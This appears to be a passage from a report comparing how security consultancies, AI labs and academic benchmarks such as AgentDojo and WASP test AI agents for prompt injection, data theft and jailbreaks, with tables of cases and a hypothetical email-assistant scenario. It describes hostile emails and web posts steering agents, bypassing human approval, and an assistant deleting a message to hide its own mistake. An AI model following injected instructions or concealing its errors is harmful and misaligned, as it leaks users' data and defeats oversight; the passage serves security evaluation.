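Those figures depended heavily on the attacks. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that it had used AgentDojo to develop new attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. A fixed public benchmark is good for comparing defences under equal conditions, but a low attack success rate on it can quickly become misleading.

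WASP, a 2025 successor from Ivan Evtimov and colleagues at Meta, tests agents that browse the web. It assumes a weaker attacker, who can post on a site but does not control it, like the Reddit commenter in Brave's attack on Comet. Agents began to follow the injected instructions in up to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". Such attacks could become more dangerous as agents become more capable, unless agents also get better at ignoring them. WASP and BrowseSafe++ both use academic methods, although their researchers work for companies that build models.

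### Do consultancies test for data theft and labs for catastrophe?

The consultancies' own releases only partly fit the common view that consultancies worry about stolen data and labs about catastrophe.

| Case | Object tested | Assumed attacker | Harm | Measure of success | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Hill | A model whose weights the tester has | A user | Leaked instructions, harmful text | Rules that check the reply | The client or the model's developer |
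| NetSPI's benchmark | 23 rented models, some with guardrails | A persistent user | Harmful text | Breakability and usability | An organisation choosing a model |
| Spikee | Applications, guardrails and models | The author of a hostile document, or a user | Stolen data and hostile scripts; harmful text in newer collections | A canary or a judge | The client's engineers |
| Comet audit | One browser's assistant | The owner of a web page | Stolen email | Working exploits | Perplexity |
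| Anamorpher | Products that shrink images | Someone who supplies an image | Stolen data | Working exploits | The products' makers |
| Augustus | Mostly models, and some tool servers | Mostly a user | Mostly jailbreaks and harmful text | A detector's score | The client |
| Jailbreaker | LLM systems | A user | Whatever the system should refuse | A judge's score, compared with a baseline | The system's developer |
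| TrustedSec's benchmark | Self-hosted models | The model | A break-in at a practice shop | Text in the response | TrustedSec |

Spikee, the Comet audit and Anamorpher mainly test for data theft. NetSPI's benchmark, Jailbreaker and much of Augustus instead measure whether a model will produce something it should refuse, and Broken Hill covers both.

The type of system tested explains the pattern better than the type of organisation testing it. A bare model has no inbox, customer records or tools, so there is little to steal, and testers mostly measure what it will write. Spikee gets around this by supplying a document and a task along with the attack. When a consultancy tests a finished product, as Trail of Bits did with Comet, there is real data to steal.

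The same reasoning applies to labs, which now sell coding agents and browser assistants as well as models, and include prompt-injection tests for these products in their system cards. Labs still differ in testing for catastrophic risks. None of the eight cases tests whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, or looks for misbehaviour that a model conceals. Augustus and NetSPI's benchmark may include requests about weapons, but a successful jailbreak shows only that the model answered.

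These cases are not a representative sample of consultancies' work either, because confidentiality probably hides more findings about data theft than about jailbreaks.

### One email assistant, three tests

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a rented model and can search mail, summarize it and send messages. The table shows who would probably find each of five hypothetical faults.

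| Fault | Consultancy | Lab | Academic benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant forward a password-reset code | Yes, in this product | As a general rate for the model | As a general rate in a simulated mailbox |
| The search tool opens any mailbox the model names, without checking permissions | Yes | No | No |
| The company's guardrail blocks one ordinary email in ten | Only if the test includes harmless mail | Only if the lab makes the guardrail | Yes, if researchers test the same guardrail |
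| With enough effort, a user can get help with a nerve agent | Unlikely | Yes | Perhaps, if it is on the list of requests |
| Once in 10,000 tasks, the assistant deletes a message to hide its own mistake | No | Possibly | Unlikely |

A consultant would start with the assistant's tools and the data each one can reach. They would find the missing permission check in the search tool by reading the code, and could confirm it using only an employee's account. To test the hostile email, the consultant could send 60 versions containing a canary, as Capitella did. If any worked, the company could stop the assistant from sending mail to new addresses without confirmation. Researchers have found ways to get past human approval in some agents, so the confirmation step would need testing too.

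A clean result would be less informative, because even if all 60 emails failed, the true success rate for emails of that kind could still be about 5%. In 60 tasks, the consultant would also have only about a 0.6% chance of seeing the deleted message, a fault that happens on average once in 10,000 tasks. A lab that ran 30,000 suitable tasks would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, if the model behaved the same way during tests and somebody recognised the deletion as misbehaviour.

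The lab would also have tested the model against injections. At a success rate of 0.41%, about four of every 1,000 hostile emails would work, but a rate measured on coding tasks may not hold for email. The lab can't know about the company's search tool, and better training won't fix the missing permission check. An employee can exploit it without an injection by asking for the chief executive's mail.

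AgentDojo's simulated office resembles this product quite closely. An academic team could use it to compare several models and guardrails, and measure how many ordinary tasks each combination completes. The results would help the company choose what to build on. However, the benchmark would not test the company's own code, and its attacks may be older than the ones the company will face.

Consultancies, labs and academics can also all miss the same fault. If a lab updates its model six months after a consultancy tested it in a company's product, the lab will have tested the new version, but nobody will have tested that version in the product unless the company pays for another engagement or reruns the consultancy's attacks itself.

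### Why their priorities differ

Labs concentrate on severe harms partly because one model reaches so many people. A missing permission check affects one company, but a model that helps with weapons or breaks into networks could harm people who have never used it. The lab is also the only organisation that can retrain a closed model or refuse to release it, while a consultancy that found a dangerous ability during an engagement could do little more than report it. When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it strengthened its safeguards and security controls before deployment.

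Clients mostly want to hear about problems they can fix, and the contract gives the consultant a few days or weeks to find them. Testing whether data can be stolen therefore makes sense, since one working exploit is enough to justify a repair. Measuring jailbreaks is easier to defend when a client is choosing a model, as NetSPI intended, or could be seriously embarrassed by what its chatbot writes. Cost and convenience might explain why so many of the firms' tools test bare models, since a bare model is easy to reach and the same prompts work for every client. The firms' other commercial reasons for their choices would not explain this.

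Academics usually can't get into a company's private product, and a result that depends on one would be hard for anyone else to check. So they build simulated mailboxes and shared lists of harmful requests. They also have good reason to study attacks nobody has used yet, because a general method can outlast the models it was first tested on, as GCG did when it was reused in Broken Hill and Augustus.
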